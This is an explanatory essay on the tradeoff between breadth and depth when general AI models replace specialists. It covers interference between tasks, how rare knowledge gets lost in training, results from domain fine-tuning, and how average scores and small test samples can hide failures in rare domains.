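# Breadth versus depth when general AI models replace specialists

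## General models, specialists and what it means to replace one with the other

A general model is an AI model trained on very broad data and used for many unrelated tasks. The same model can draft a contract, translate a leaflet and answer a question about a rash. A specialist is either a human expert or a system built or tuned for one domain. General models have taken over a lot of work that both kinds of specialist used to do, and in many domains they do it better. But quality can rise on average while falling in some kinds of cases that are rare, high-stakes or little tested. People often call this trading depth for breadth.

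### Where the line between general and specialised runs

The European Union's AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. *General-purpose AI models*, a guidance page from the Bundesnetzagentur, the German network regulator, quotes this definition and contrasts such models with one that finds faults in components on a production line. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives ranking search results, classifying animal species and playing chess as examples of narrow AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also classes self-driving cars as narrow, so a narrow system may need considerable skill.

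The line between general models and specialists is less firm than such lists suggest. *Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) classes AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as narrow because it performs a single task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the later AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose because such models also help to predict how proteins interact and where small molecules bind. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades generality in levels, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such criteria, reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to the two-way split used by Morris and colleagues. To count as general in a replacement, a model only needs to cover far more kinds of task than the specialist it replaces.

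### How developers make and test a general model

Most of the general models that replace specialists are large language models. These learn to produce, translate or summarise text from a large collection of examples, called training data, and many current ones also handle images and sound. The leading models learn from an immense number of examples from across the internet, and they tend to learn a fact less well when it seldom appears in that data.

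After this first round of training, developers can fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller collection of data from one domain, such as radiological images. This can turn a general model into a specialist. Retrieval leaves the model unchanged and instead uses the software around it to search the web or a company's own files when a question arrives. The software supplies the documents it finds along with the question, so an older model can use a statute passed last month.

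In thinking mode, a model writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model that skipped the intermediate steps answered "sugar cube" and explained at length why that fitted. A model that wrote them out checked a pencil, a candle and coffee beans against each line and chose the coffee bean. Thinking mode matters when comparing a model with a specialist, because the same model can give different answers with it on and off.

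A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. When a task has no answer key, as with an essay or legal advice, testers often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades the output of other models.

People rarely use a model on its own. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat interface, web access and other parts. A company can also build a product for one profession on another firm's general model by adding retrieval, instructions or an interface. Such products blur the distinction between general models and specialists. *DBES* (2026), a benchmark paper on specialisation inside large models, describes a "general-then-specialized" pathway as frequent in applications. In this pathway, a general model supplies the understanding of the task, and later techniques bring the output up to professional requirements.

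### Three replacements under one name

Replacing a specialist model with a general one means switching from one piece of software to another. *More on AI Translation* (languagehat, 2025) quotes an example from the translator Victoria Livingstone. A client once sent her a Spanish text in which Google Translate, a tool built for translation, had turned "HIP's asthma program" into asthma of the hip, though HIP stood for Health Insurance Plan. When Livingstone recently gave ChatGPT the phrase with no further context, it kept the acronym and conveyed the meaning correctly. The example illustrates a switch of tools, but it isn't a fair comparison because the two translations were produced years apart.

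Finance offers a better-supported example. BloombergGPT's developers trained the model, which had 50 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), mainly on Bloomberg's financial news, filings and prices. Hasan, Oettl and Samila (2025), in *From Model Design to Organizational Design*, recount that it did better on financial tasks than general models such as GPT-3 but had weaker results outside finance. GPT-4 then outperformed it on specialised financial tasks while remaining general. Hasan and colleagues attribute this to greater scale and complexity, which let a newer model improve at both specialised and general tasks.

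Even between two models, "replace" can have several meanings, and *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026), a review of 186 papers, distinguishes eight. A language model may match a specialist model's accuracy and still need more examples to learn from, use far more computing power or break down on unfamiliar inputs. It also may not match the specialist in cost, speed or calibration, which is how closely the confidence a system signals matches how often it is right. Rezaee does not count it as replacement when a language model selects a specialist model, runs it and passes on the result, because the specialist is still doing the work. Removing the specialist would remove the competence too, which users can easily miss when they see only a chat window.

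A general model replaces a human expert when, for example, an office stops sending leaflets to a translator and uses a chatbot instead. *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden* (Colliander, 2026), a Swedish news report, describes more and more people considering dropping the human altogether. But a human translator may contribute more than the finished text. Livingstone and a colleague from Mexico City once had to translate into Spanish a television notice that asked viewers to imagine water pollution as rubber duckies. The colleague objected that the toy is an American icon and that a literal version would sound bizarre. As Livingstone remembers it, they wrote "toys" instead. Years later, ChatGPT gave a grammatical literal translation of the same sentence. The colleague had questioned the assignment before carrying it out, and graders who compare finished texts will notice that contribution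 only if they know to look for it.

In the third case, a general model replaces a specialist product that itself runs on a general model. Advisers at the bank Morgan Stanley have a tool called Debrief which, according to Hasan and colleagues, produces a meeting summary, a draft follow-up email and updated client records about forty seconds after a conversation with a client. The tool relies on data pipelines that meet regulatory demands, an indexed store of documents and a group that oversees the system. An adviser who pasted meeting notes into an ordinary chatbot instead might be using an equally good model, or the same one, so any loss would come from lacking these other parts. In medicine, products of this type now compete with plain general models to answer the same questions.

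One organisation can go through more than one of these changes. According to Hasan and colleagues, a customer-service bot at the payments company Klarna handled 2.3 million chats in a month in early 2024, the workload of 700 agents. In that case, a specialist product took over work from people. Sending the same customers to a plain chatbot later would be a different replacement, with a different baseline. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing a system as a whole, with its built-in tools, because results for the core model alone do not represent what people will use. The paper acknowledges that this makes a model's apparent intelligence depend on what surrounds it, as if picking up a calculator made a person cleverer. That drawback hardly matters for a decision about replacement, because customers get their answers from the whole system.

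General models can also be combined with specialists, which should not be counted as replacement. *Why Specialist Models Still Matter* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that keeps general language models, specialist medical models and clinicians separate. In experiments on three clinical decision tasks, general and specialist models together did better than either type alone. The design also calls in a clinician when uncertainty is high, which is an example of deferral, where a general model passes a case to a specialist.

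### Breadth and depth

Morris and colleagues wrote their scheme to track progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that matches people on all or almost all cognitive tasks, but the scheme's two dimensions are also useful here. Depth is how well a system performs a given task compared with people. Breadth is the range of tasks on which it reaches a chosen level of performance, so the same model may be broad at the level of a competent amateur and rather narrow at the level of the best tenth of professionals.

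Depth in turn depends on who the system is compared with. Morris and colleagues compare it with adults who have the relevant skill. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult as its standard, and Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. These are reasonable choices for tracking AGI, but they are too lenient for judging a replacement, which should be compared with the specialist who would otherwise have handled the case. Few people in a representative sample know anything about marine insurance, so a model could beat 99% of them on the subject and still be worse than the underwriter it replaces.

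General models also perform very differently on tasks that look alike to the user, which researchers often call jagged intelligence. In one evaluation cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday life in the United States but 12% of those about Ethiopia. A user would have had no reason to expect this difference from the form of the questions. The figures predate the current models, and the gap may have narrowed since.

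### What makes a domain a tail domain

A tail domain is a kind of case that is rare, and rarity can mean three things.

A case can be rare in training data. In *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) find no agreed definition of long-tail knowledge in the research they survey. They sort it into four kinds: linguistic (such as Amharic), cultural (such as the holidays of little-documented regions), domain-specific (such as local statutes) and temporal (such as events after the training data ends). They consider low frequency necessary but not sufficient for knowledge to count as long-tail, since how the rarity shows itself also depends on the kind of knowledge.

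A case is rare in use when it makes up a small share of the case mix, the proportions of different kinds of case that a system handles. Rarity in use varies from place to place and may not match rarity in training data. Amharic is scarce in training data but may be the language of nearly every conversation at a clinic in Addis Ababa. A help line in a small Swedish town may get a question in French only twice a year, even though French is plentiful in training data.

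Rarity in tests is a separate matter, because something common in use can still be rarely tested. Benchmarks lean heavily towards English, so a system can serve millions of speakers of another language with few test results to go by. Whole abilities can also be rarely tested. Advisers routinely need to notice when they don't know enough and ask, but Burnell and colleagues report large gaps in test coverage of metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking, which includes this ability.

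Rarity of any sort differs from difficulty and from the harm an error does. Perhaps nobody has ever asked how many days lie between 3 March and 9 June 1871, but ordinary calendar arithmetic gives the answer. A tail domain's error weight is how many times worse an error there is than an error in a common domain. It is close to zero for the winner of a village chess tournament in 1954, where a wrong answer does little harm, but it may run into the thousands for an obscure drug interaction.

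Morris and colleagues expect that once a system passes most of a broad and growing set of tests, the failures that remain untested will at some point be so atypical "as to be practically irrelevant". This is a sensible rule for deciding when to call a system general. Using it to decide when to withdraw specialists would require two further assumptions, that cases that are rare in tests are also rare in use, and that errors in those cases do little harm. Morris and colleagues do not apply the rule in that way, and they ask developers to document the mixture of performance levels in each model.

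### The worry as an argument

The case against a given replacement rests on five premises.

1. In some domain, the general model is worse than the specialist it replaces.
2. The measures that people use to judge the general model do not show this.
3. The people whom the errors affect cannot tell.
4. The organisation withdraws the specialist, so that neither a comparison nor a fallback remains.
5. The loss in that domain outweighs the gains elsewhere.

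If all five premises hold, the replacement does more harm than good and nobody is well placed to find out. Premises 1 and 2 together describe a hidden quality collapse when the fall in quality is large. Premise 3 concerns whether the patient or client can spot the mistake, which good calibration could make possible by flagging doubtful answers. Premise 4 makes the damage last, because deferral needs a specialist to receive the case and a side-by-side check needs one to compare with. The argument needs the fifth premise because the first four could all be true of a replacement that is still worth making.

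Each premise can also fail on its own. A general model may be worse at some task, but its users may see the errors at once and complain, so that somebody fixes the problem or brings the specialist back. An organisation may keep a few specialists on and catch the loss in a routine comparison. Or the general model may be better everywhere that matters, in which case premise 1 is false.

The first four premises are empirical. Premise 1 can be tested by a comparison in the domain in question, premise 2 by examining what the tests contain, and premise 3 by studying whether the people affected detect errors. Premise 4 is a fact about an organisation, though at the time of the decision it is a forecast. Premise 1 also involves a value judgement, because "worse" presupposes a standard. Someone who wants a translation to follow the wording will mark the literal rubber ducks as correct, while someone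 who wants the notice to work on Mexican viewers will mark them as a mistake. Once the parties agree on the standard, the comparison is a matter of fact.

Premise 5 mixes measurement and moral judgement throughout. We can measure how often each kind of case occurs and how often each party gets it wrong, but the error weight is partly a judgement about how bad different harms are. The gains and losses also tend to fall on different people, since many users get a slightly better or cheaper answer and a few get a much worse one. Two people with identical data may disagree about whether the convenience of the many can make up for the injury of the few, and at what rate, because that is a moral question.

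## When breadth costs depth inside a model

Premise 1 is that the general model is worse than the specialist in some domain. The usual intuition is that a model has limited room, so learning about marine insurance must push out something about skin disease. Whether that is true depends mostly on what stays fixed. If model size (the number of parameters) is fixed, adding subjects can make a model worse at those it already covered. A developer can often avoid this by enlarging the model and its training data, but that costs more and may not be possible on a fixed training budget. A buyer may also have a fixed budget per query, and a model big enough to do everything well is little help if running it exceeds that budget.

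### Interference between tasks

A language model uses the same numerical parameters for all the tasks it learns. Training adjusts them slightly after each batch of text to make that text easier to predict. Tasks interfere when an adjustment that helps one harms another, or when the model has too little capacity to learn them all well. The opposite effect, transfer, occurs when training on one task improves performance on another.

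Much of the measurement concerns languages, which researchers can add one at a time and count. In 2020, Conneau and colleagues described what became known as the curse of multilinguality: adding languages to a model can worsen its performance on the languages it already supports. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, measured the effect across 774 training runs, with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. They fitted this law to the results:

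loss = L∞ + A·K^φ / N^α + B·K^ψ / D^β

The loss is the model's average prediction error in one language. K is the number of languages, N the number of parameters and D the amount of training text per language. L∞ is the error that no amount of size or data would remove, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. The two fractions are the errors added by limited size and by limited data. The exponent φ came out at 0.11, so extra languages increase the error from limited size, but the curse is mild. The exponent ψ came out at −0.04, so transfer between languages offsets part of the curse by slightly reducing the text that each language needs.

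According to the law, a developer who wants to cover four times as many languages with no loss in any of them needs 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the total text. Training compute grows with the product of the two, so it rises to about 3.8 times the original. Four separate models of the original size would take four times the compute to train, so the single broad model saves very little. It also takes more compute to run, since each answer passes through a model 40% larger. A buyer who cares only about the price of a Swahili answer would be slightly better off with the narrower model.

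Other recent results differ on how severe the curse is, mostly because they cover different tasks and stages of training. *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026) tests one model of fixed size on rewriting informal spellings in standard form. Performance peaked at two or three languages on average and had fallen about 40% at twelve, or 52% when the total amount of training text was also capped. *English is Not All You Need* (2026) adds languages during post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. More languages generally helped or did no harm. The one clear decline was in the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, at writing requests to other software. Models of 1.7 and 8 billion parameters kept their gains on the same task.

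There is also a mathematical reason to expect models to have room for many languages. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the capacity of a model's internal representations needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages, so going from 100 languages to 200 would require no more extra capacity than going from 10 to 20. The theorem concerns the structure of those representations. The paper still finds a curse of multilinguality in trained models, and the size of that curse depends on data, computing power and how the models are tested.

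Languages share grammar, vocabulary and subject matter, so a model can reuse much of what it has learned from one when learning another, but knowing one person's date of birth doesn't help it learn anyone else's. Earlier experiments found that when a model trains only on invented biographies, the number it can memorise grows in proportion to its size. Limited capacity is therefore a serious constraint on this kind of knowledge, and it matters which facts the model leaves out.

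### How rare knowledge gets lost

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one, and each error produces a correction to the model's parameters. Badhe and colleagues describe how this works against rare facts, because the expected correction from a fact is proportional to how often the fact appears. A common fact repeatedly produces corrections in the same direction, but a rare fact does so only occasionally, and corrections from the text in between may overwrite them.

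Guessing what is typical is also an easier way for the model to reduce its error than learning the fact. If a text mentions a person born in eighteenth-century France, guessing "peasant" will be right often enough to lower the average loss, even though the model has learned nothing about that person. Asked later about the same person, the model may give the same plausible guess as fluently as it states things it has learned well.

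Tokenisers, the software that cuts text into tokens, add to the problem. Developers usually build them to encode the whole training collection in as few tokens as possible, so they give each common English word its own token but break rare names and words from little-written languages into several fragments. The model then has to learn such a name as a sequence of fragments that also appear in unrelated words.

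Inside the model, frequent features crowd out rare ones. A feature is a property that the model represents, such as "this text is about tax". Models represent more features than they have dimensions, so the representations overlap. Frequent features overlap least, while rare ones overlap heavily with others, and activity from a common feature can obscure a rare one.

Badhe and colleagues list two further losses after this initial training. When developers train a model on human preferences, it can learn to hedge or give generic answers to obscure questions, because a specific answer risks a penalty. The software that picks each token also often discards the least likely candidates, which makes the text more coherent but may remove the correct token for a rare fact.

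Repetition alone does not always solve this. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies, each giving a birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer, into ordinary web text. A model of 70 million parameters memorised almost none of the 320,000 biographies when they made up 10% to 25% of the training text. Its accuracy began to climb when their share exceeded 30%. At a 20% share, accuracy stayed close to zero even when the researchers trained the model for sixteen times as long, so that each biography appeared about 3,000 times.

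Gu and colleagues explain this by comparing the model to somebody packing a knapsack, with each unit of capacity going where it reduces the total error most. As long as learning common patterns in web text reduces the error more than learning biographies, no capacity goes to the biographies. Capacity shifts to them suddenly once they make up enough of the training data, or once the model is large enough that learning more web patterns helps less. The share of biographies needed for this shift falls as models grow, following a power law, and the researchers saw similar jumps in models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. They also found a jump in a simple mathematical skill, calculating the slope between two points, so the effect is not confined to memorised facts.

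These experiments show how a specialist model can outperform a general model of the same size. Its developer raises the domain's share of the training data past the threshold, while the developer of a general model has to balance that domain against everything else. The experiments also show why a model can remain poor in a rare domain while its average performance improves. Its general error falls smoothly as it grows, but its performance in the rare domain may barely improve until it reaches a certain size. To test one remedy, Gu and colleagues threw away a random part of the specialist data so that the rest appeared more often, and the model memorised more biographies in total.

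### From missing knowledge to failed recall

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how models' accuracy on trivia questions varied with the number of training documents that mentioned both the subject of the question and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten such documents and more than 55% when there were about ten thousand.

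The researchers checked in two ways whether rare questions were simply harder. People who could read the relevant background text did best on the questions with the fewest documents, the opposite of the models' pattern. The researchers also trained a model of 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time after deleting the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on the questions that originally had many documents, which suggests that the documents had caused the better performance.

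They doubted that more data or larger models would solve the problem, though they considered retrieval promising. Adding other text collections would help little, because facts rare in one were usually rare in the others. They estimated, by extending the trend from existing models, that a model would need about a quadrillion parameters, thousands of times as many as BLOOM-176B, to reach competitive accuracy on questions about rare facts.

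Recent models have made that diagnosis look incomplete. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) separate what a model has stored from what it can recall. They drew 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave the model the original passage up to the point where the fact appears and checked whether it could supply the missing name or date. To test recall, they left out the passage and asked four questions about the fact, varying the wording and asking in both directions. For example, a model might correctly say where Oasis played its first gig but be unable to say which band played its first gig at that club. A model counted as knowing a fact only if it reliably answered all four questions.

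GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but, without thinking mode, failed to recall 25% to 33%. Storage rates for popular and rare facts differed by only a few percentage points, while recall rates often differed by more than 25 points. The models still do worse on rare facts, but the difficulty has partly shifted from storing them to recalling them.

The good news about storage may not extend to every tail domain. Calderon and colleagues chose Wikipedia partly because developers are likely to give it priority in training, so even a fact on a seldom-visited page has probably appeared in the training text. But the customs of one county court, or the way a particular hospital doses a drug, may never have appeared in any training text.

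### Transfer and the generalist theorem

Depth in one domain often depends on material from outside it. A model that reads contracts also needs to understand dates, negation and arithmetic, and most of the text it can learn these from is not legal. A specialist trained only on a small domain lacks that outside material. This is the main argument against treating breadth as a drawback.

Longpre and colleagues measured how transfer varies between languages by comparing a model trained only on a target language with one trained half on that language and half on another. They measured how much longer the bilingual model took to reach the same error. If it took exactly twice as long, the second language had neither helped nor hurt, because both models had read the same amount of the target language. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages, and languages with a shared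 script or family tended to help each other more. But how much one language helped another did not predict how much it was helped in return, and some languages with little data, such as Urdu and Pashto, showed marked interference with every partner considered. A rare domain may therefore gain little from other data even if it needs that help most.

They also compared training a single-language specialist from scratch with fine-tuning an existing multilingual model. Fine-tuning was better for shorter training runs, but for models with 2 billion parameters, training from scratch caught up after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Few narrow domains have nearly that much text. For most, the practical choice is between a general model and a specialist made from one, which inherits much of the general model's breadth.

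*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) proves a condition under which no specialist can beat a general model. The result concerns excess loss, the part of a model's prediction error that perfect use of the available evidence would have avoided. If a model trained on an even mixture of tasks reaches zero excess loss on the mixture, it also has zero excess loss on each task, so no specialist can do better on any of them. The proof relies mainly on the fact that excess loss is never negative, so an average of zero requires every part to be zero.

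The other half of the theorem concerns specialists. A specialist may treat two situations as the same because its own task never requires telling them apart. If another task requires that distinction, the specialist will make avoidable errors on it that the general model will not make.

The proof assumes a finite set of possible situations, a model that uses the same parameters for every task, and the best possible use of whatever distinctions the model has stored. Most importantly, it requires an excess loss of exactly zero. If the average excess loss across 1,000 equally weighted tasks is 0.001, the model may be nearly perfect on all of them, or it may be perfect on 999 and have an excess loss of 1 on the last. A model also cannot reach zero if it is too small to store all the distinctions its tasks require. The theorem therefore shows that breadth does not reduce depth once a model has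 enough capacity and has learned perfectly, but it gives no guarantee for the models people use.

Dalla Riva's account of imperfect models supports the worry about tail domains. He adds a penalty for complexity and works out when the benefit of distinguishing two situations exceeds that penalty. The benefit is the improvement in prediction, averaged over the contexts in the training data. If the distinction matters only in rare contexts, that average is small, and the model does better by merging the two. The penalty is a simplified stand-in for the real training process, and his experiments use tiny models and texts such as *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* in several languages. Still, his calculation uses a different method from the knapsack model of Gu and colleagues and gives the same result, that a model first loses whatever contributes least to its average score.

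The training mixture also has to include the domain. If two situations never produce different text in the training data, nothing in training rewards the model for telling them apart. Two models can have identical training losses and disagree completely about such a case, so even a perfect score on everything the developer measured would be no evidence of how a model handles it.

### What domain training has bought in practice

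The domain-trained models of 2023 lost their lead quickly. GPT-4 overtook BloombergGPT on specialised financial tasks. Google's Med-PaLM, a general model adapted to medical questions, scored about as well as any system of its time on licensing-exam questions. By the end of 2023, Microsoft researchers reported that GPT-4, with careful prompting and no medical fine-tuning, had outscored Med-PaLM's successor on such questions.

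Both cases show that a large enough increase in scale can outweigh the benefit of specialisation. They don't show that a model can gain breadth without losing depth, because the models differed in scale as well as breadth, and neither comparison included a version of GPT-4 trained further on the domain. This distinction matters for the theory but hardly matters to a buyer, who is choosing between the products on sale.

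A comparison at equal size is therefore more informative. Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, compared a general Llama model of 8 billion parameters with UltraMedical, a version of the same model fine-tuned on medical text. One task was to read a note from a patient's record and choose the right definition of a term from five options. The general model got 76.1% right and the medical one 74.1%, a difference small enough to be chance. The other task was to decide whether a word in a note was jargon. The general model scored 58.8% and the medical one 53.1%, a statistically significant difference. Neither did well, since guessing would have scored 50%.

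Of the 368 items that only the medical model got wrong on the jargon question, 367 were ordinary words it had labelled as jargon. Fine-tuning had apparently taught it to treat anything in a clinical note as technical. It was also more overconfident in both tasks, with its accuracy falling short of its stated confidence, particularly when that confidence was high. A buyer who chose the medical model for safety would therefore have got slightly worse answers and less warning that they might be wrong.

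Keng and Sun then found that much the same internal components carried the knowledge of jargon in both models. The medical model gave more weight to the ones that favoured calling a word jargon. When the researchers adjusted only those weights, the gap closed. At least here, fine-tuning had changed how the model used its knowledge without adding much to it. The study covered one pair of small models on two narrow tasks, so it doesn't show what would happen in diagnosis or with better fine-tuning. It does refute the assumption that a model labelled medical must know medical language better than the general model it came from.

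Azmine Toushik Wasi takes the opposite view in the 2026 paper *Position*, arguing that general models are intrinsically unsuited to biomedical work. Several of its concerns are sound. Errors in medicine can be fatal, data on rare diseases is scarce, and clinicians need to be able to check what a system tells them. Wasi also points out that rare diseases affect 260 to 440 million people worldwide, and that money spent on ever larger models can't be used to detect one of those diseases early. These are good reasons to fund specialist systems and to test them.

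The formal argument is weaker. Wasi calculates the risk of a general model as the number of tasks, times its error rate, times the cost of an error. For a specialist model, he counts only one task. If a general model handles ten tasks and errs 5% of the time, while specialist models err 10% of the time, his formula makes the general model five times as risky as a specialist. But a hospital that needs all ten tasks done would need ten specialist models, which together would make twice as many errors as the general model. The cost of an error cancels out of the comparison, so the argument cannot show that higher stakes favour specialists. When both sides do the same work, the comparison depends only on which makes fewer errors, and Wasi assumes that specialists do.

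Wasi also argues that unrelated medical tasks add noise to each other, especially when their signals point in opposite directions, but in his own equation opposed signals reduce the total variance. Scarce data can also be a reason to borrow from other domains, as is sometimes done for small languages. To show that large models are unreliable, Wasi notes that even medically adapted ones such as Med-PaLM reach only 60% to 70% on medical benchmarks, but this counts at least as much against relying on adaptation.

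The case for specialisation is stronger when the task needs a different kind of system. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) uses AlphaFold as its main example. AlphaFold's developers designed its architecture and training around protein structure and made large gains in accuracy. That is a much deeper form of specialisation than fine-tuning a chatbot on medical text, so evidence that one works is weak evidence that the other does.

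### Retrieval, thinking mode and mixture-of-experts

Developers can also change the tradeoff without making every part of the model bigger, although each method leaves some of the problem in place.

Retrieval lets a model look up rare facts in documents instead of relying on its parameters. In experiments by Kandpal and colleagues, a model's accuracy depended much less on how many relevant documents it had seen in training when it was given one to read. The search still worked somewhat less well for facts that appear in few documents. Retrieval also works only if somebody has written the fact down, and a translator's sense that a joke won't be funny in Mexico City may not be written anywhere. Even with the right document, a model that misreads the jargon in a patient's record can misread the same jargon in a retrieved guideline.

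Thinking mode helps a model recover facts that it has stored but cannot recall directly. Calderon and colleagues found that it recovered 40% to 65% of such facts, with the largest gains on rare facts and reversed questions. It helps much less when the model has not stored the fact. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) tested Gemma-4-12B, an open model, on a large bank of facts in Arabic and English. Thinking raised the share of known facts from 6.5% to 9.0% in Arabic and from 10.0% to 11.7% in English, but more than three-quarters of the facts remained unknown in each language.

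A larger open model, gpt-oss-120b, gained 4.6 percentage points in Arabic when it wrote about twenty times as many reasoning tokens. At least 99% of the reasoning tokens it wrote on facts it did not know led to a wrong answer. Both models also wrote about twice as much on facts they did not know as on facts they did, so a long chain of reasoning does not indicate a reliable answer. Dalla Riva's framework explains this limit. Reasoning can make better use of a distinction the model has stored, but it cannot separate two situations that the model treats identically under every possible prompt.

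A mixture-of-experts model increases capacity by using many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. The experts are parts of a general model and learn their roles in training, so they are not specialists in the usual sense. Developers can add a lot of capacity while the computation per token stays about the same, so breadth has less effect on the price of a query. The operator still has to keep all the experts in memory. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) offers a formula for how capacity should grow as developers add languages. On new configurations, its predictions had 28% less error than those of the best earlier formula.

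Some of these models divide the work by domain. *DBES* measured how unevenly models spread text from each domain across their expert sub-networks, with zero meaning perfectly even use. The largest Qwen model tested scored 0.99 on medical text and 0.94 on legal text, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.31 on both. Domains that use separate experts should interfere less with each other, but *DBES* warns that such specialisation is not enough for good performance. Added capacity makes room for rare knowledge but does not make it more frequent in the training data, and an expert that seldom receives text from a rare domain has little chance to learn it.

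Even a model with ample capacity may have to divide limited instructions among several jobs within a single query. *Economy of Minds* (2026) describes a system in which software agents bid to carry out the next step of a financial research task. The researchers added a general agent with access to all four of the system's tools and expected it might take over, but specialised agents kept winning auctions. The paper attributes this to the general agent having to spread its limited instructions over searching, accounting checks, calculation and formatting, while each specialist could devote its instructions to one part of the job. This is only suggestive, because an agent can win an auction without giving a better answer. But it shows how narrow instructions could remain useful to a buyer with a fixed price per query, even if the underlying model has learned everything the task requires.

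## How an average score can hide a failing domain

Premise 2 is that the measures people use to judge the general model don't show where it is worse. The usual measure is an average over test cases, so each domain counts in proportion to its share of them. The average can therefore rise while accuracy in a small domain falls sharply. Testers can examine the small domain separately, but they may have too few cases from it, have no reliable way to grade them, or not know the domain exists.

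### A worked example

In an invented example, an office handles 10,000 cases a year, 97% of them common and 3% rare. A general model would be right in 96% of the common cases and 60% of the rare ones. The specialist who now does the work is right in 93% of the common cases and 88% of the rare ones.

| | Cases | Specialist's errors | General model's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 9,700 | 679 | 388 |
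| Rare | 300 | 36 | 120 |
| All | 10,000 | 715 | 508 |
| Overall accuracy | | 92.9% | 94.9% |

The general model scores two percentage points higher overall and makes 207 fewer errors, but errors in rare cases more than triple, from 36 to 120. Because rare cases are only 3% of the total, the 28-point drop in their accuracy lowers the overall score by just 0.03 × 28 = 0.84 points. The 3-point gain in common cases raises it by 0.97 × 3 = 2.91 points.

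The overall score could hide an even worse failure. Even if the general model got all 300 rare cases wrong, it would still score 93.1% and beat the specialist. The general model makes 291 fewer errors on common cases but 84 more on rare ones, so whether the replacement is a mistake depends on how much weight the office gives to each kind of error.

Sorting the errors by type of case would reveal the failure, because the rare cases make up 3% of the work but produce 24% of the general model's errors. The office can do this only if it records the type of each case and somebody knows which answers were wrong.

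### How little a small sample reveals

Before switching, the office might test both on 500 cases drawn from its ordinary work. About 15 of these would be rare. If each performed exactly at its true rate, the general model would get 9 of the 15 right and the specialist about 13.

Nine out of 15 is 60%, but with so few cases, luck could have changed the score a lot. The 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that it would contain the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests, runs from about 36% to 80%. The comparison with the specialist is just as weak. Suppose the specialist got the same 9 cases right and 4 more. If the two were equally good, each of those 4 disagreements would be like a coin toss, and all 4 would go the same way one time in eight. To have a good chance of detecting the gap, the office would need roughly 40 rare cases, which means drawing about 1,300 cases from its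 ordinary work.

The interval of 36% to 80% comes from the Wilson method. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends this method or a Bayesian one for small tests. Many evaluations instead use a formula based on the central limit theorem, which works for thousands of cases but usually gives intervals that are too narrow when there are few. If a model gets 15 out of 15, the formula gives an interval of zero width, which would mean the model's true accuracy is exactly 100%.

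Some well-known benchmarks also have small categories. Bowyer and colleagues point out that FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, had around 300 problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems. Some category scores therefore meant almost nothing, even though the overall score could be reasonably precise.

### The rule of three

A system can pass every case in a test and still have a substantial failure rate. If its true failure rate is p, the chance that it passes n independent cases without failing is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n. This result, known as the rule of three, means that after n cases without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence is about 3/n. After 300 cases without a failure, the true rate could still be 1%.

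*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a 2026 paper on tests that try to provoke harmful answers, applies this reasoning to AI models. If 520 prompts produce no harmful answers, the true rate could still be 0.57%, or about one in 174. A model that gave a harmful answer to one prompt in a thousand would have a 59% chance of giving none in a 520-prompt test. Reducing that chance to below 5% would take nearly 3,000 prompts, and the largest test suite the paper reviews has 2,100.

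Drug researchers have long used the rule for side effects that a trial did not detect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, notes that the rule also applies to subgroups, such as patients of one age or sex. If a system made no errors in the office's 500 test cases, its overall error rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. But only 15 of those cases would come from the rare domain, so the error rate there could be nearly 20%.

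The rule also assumes that testers notice every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for reviewers of medical studies, tells them to check how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. Similarly, a grader who can't recognise wrong answers about marine insurance will report no failures even when there are some.

### Hidden stratification and worst-group accuracy

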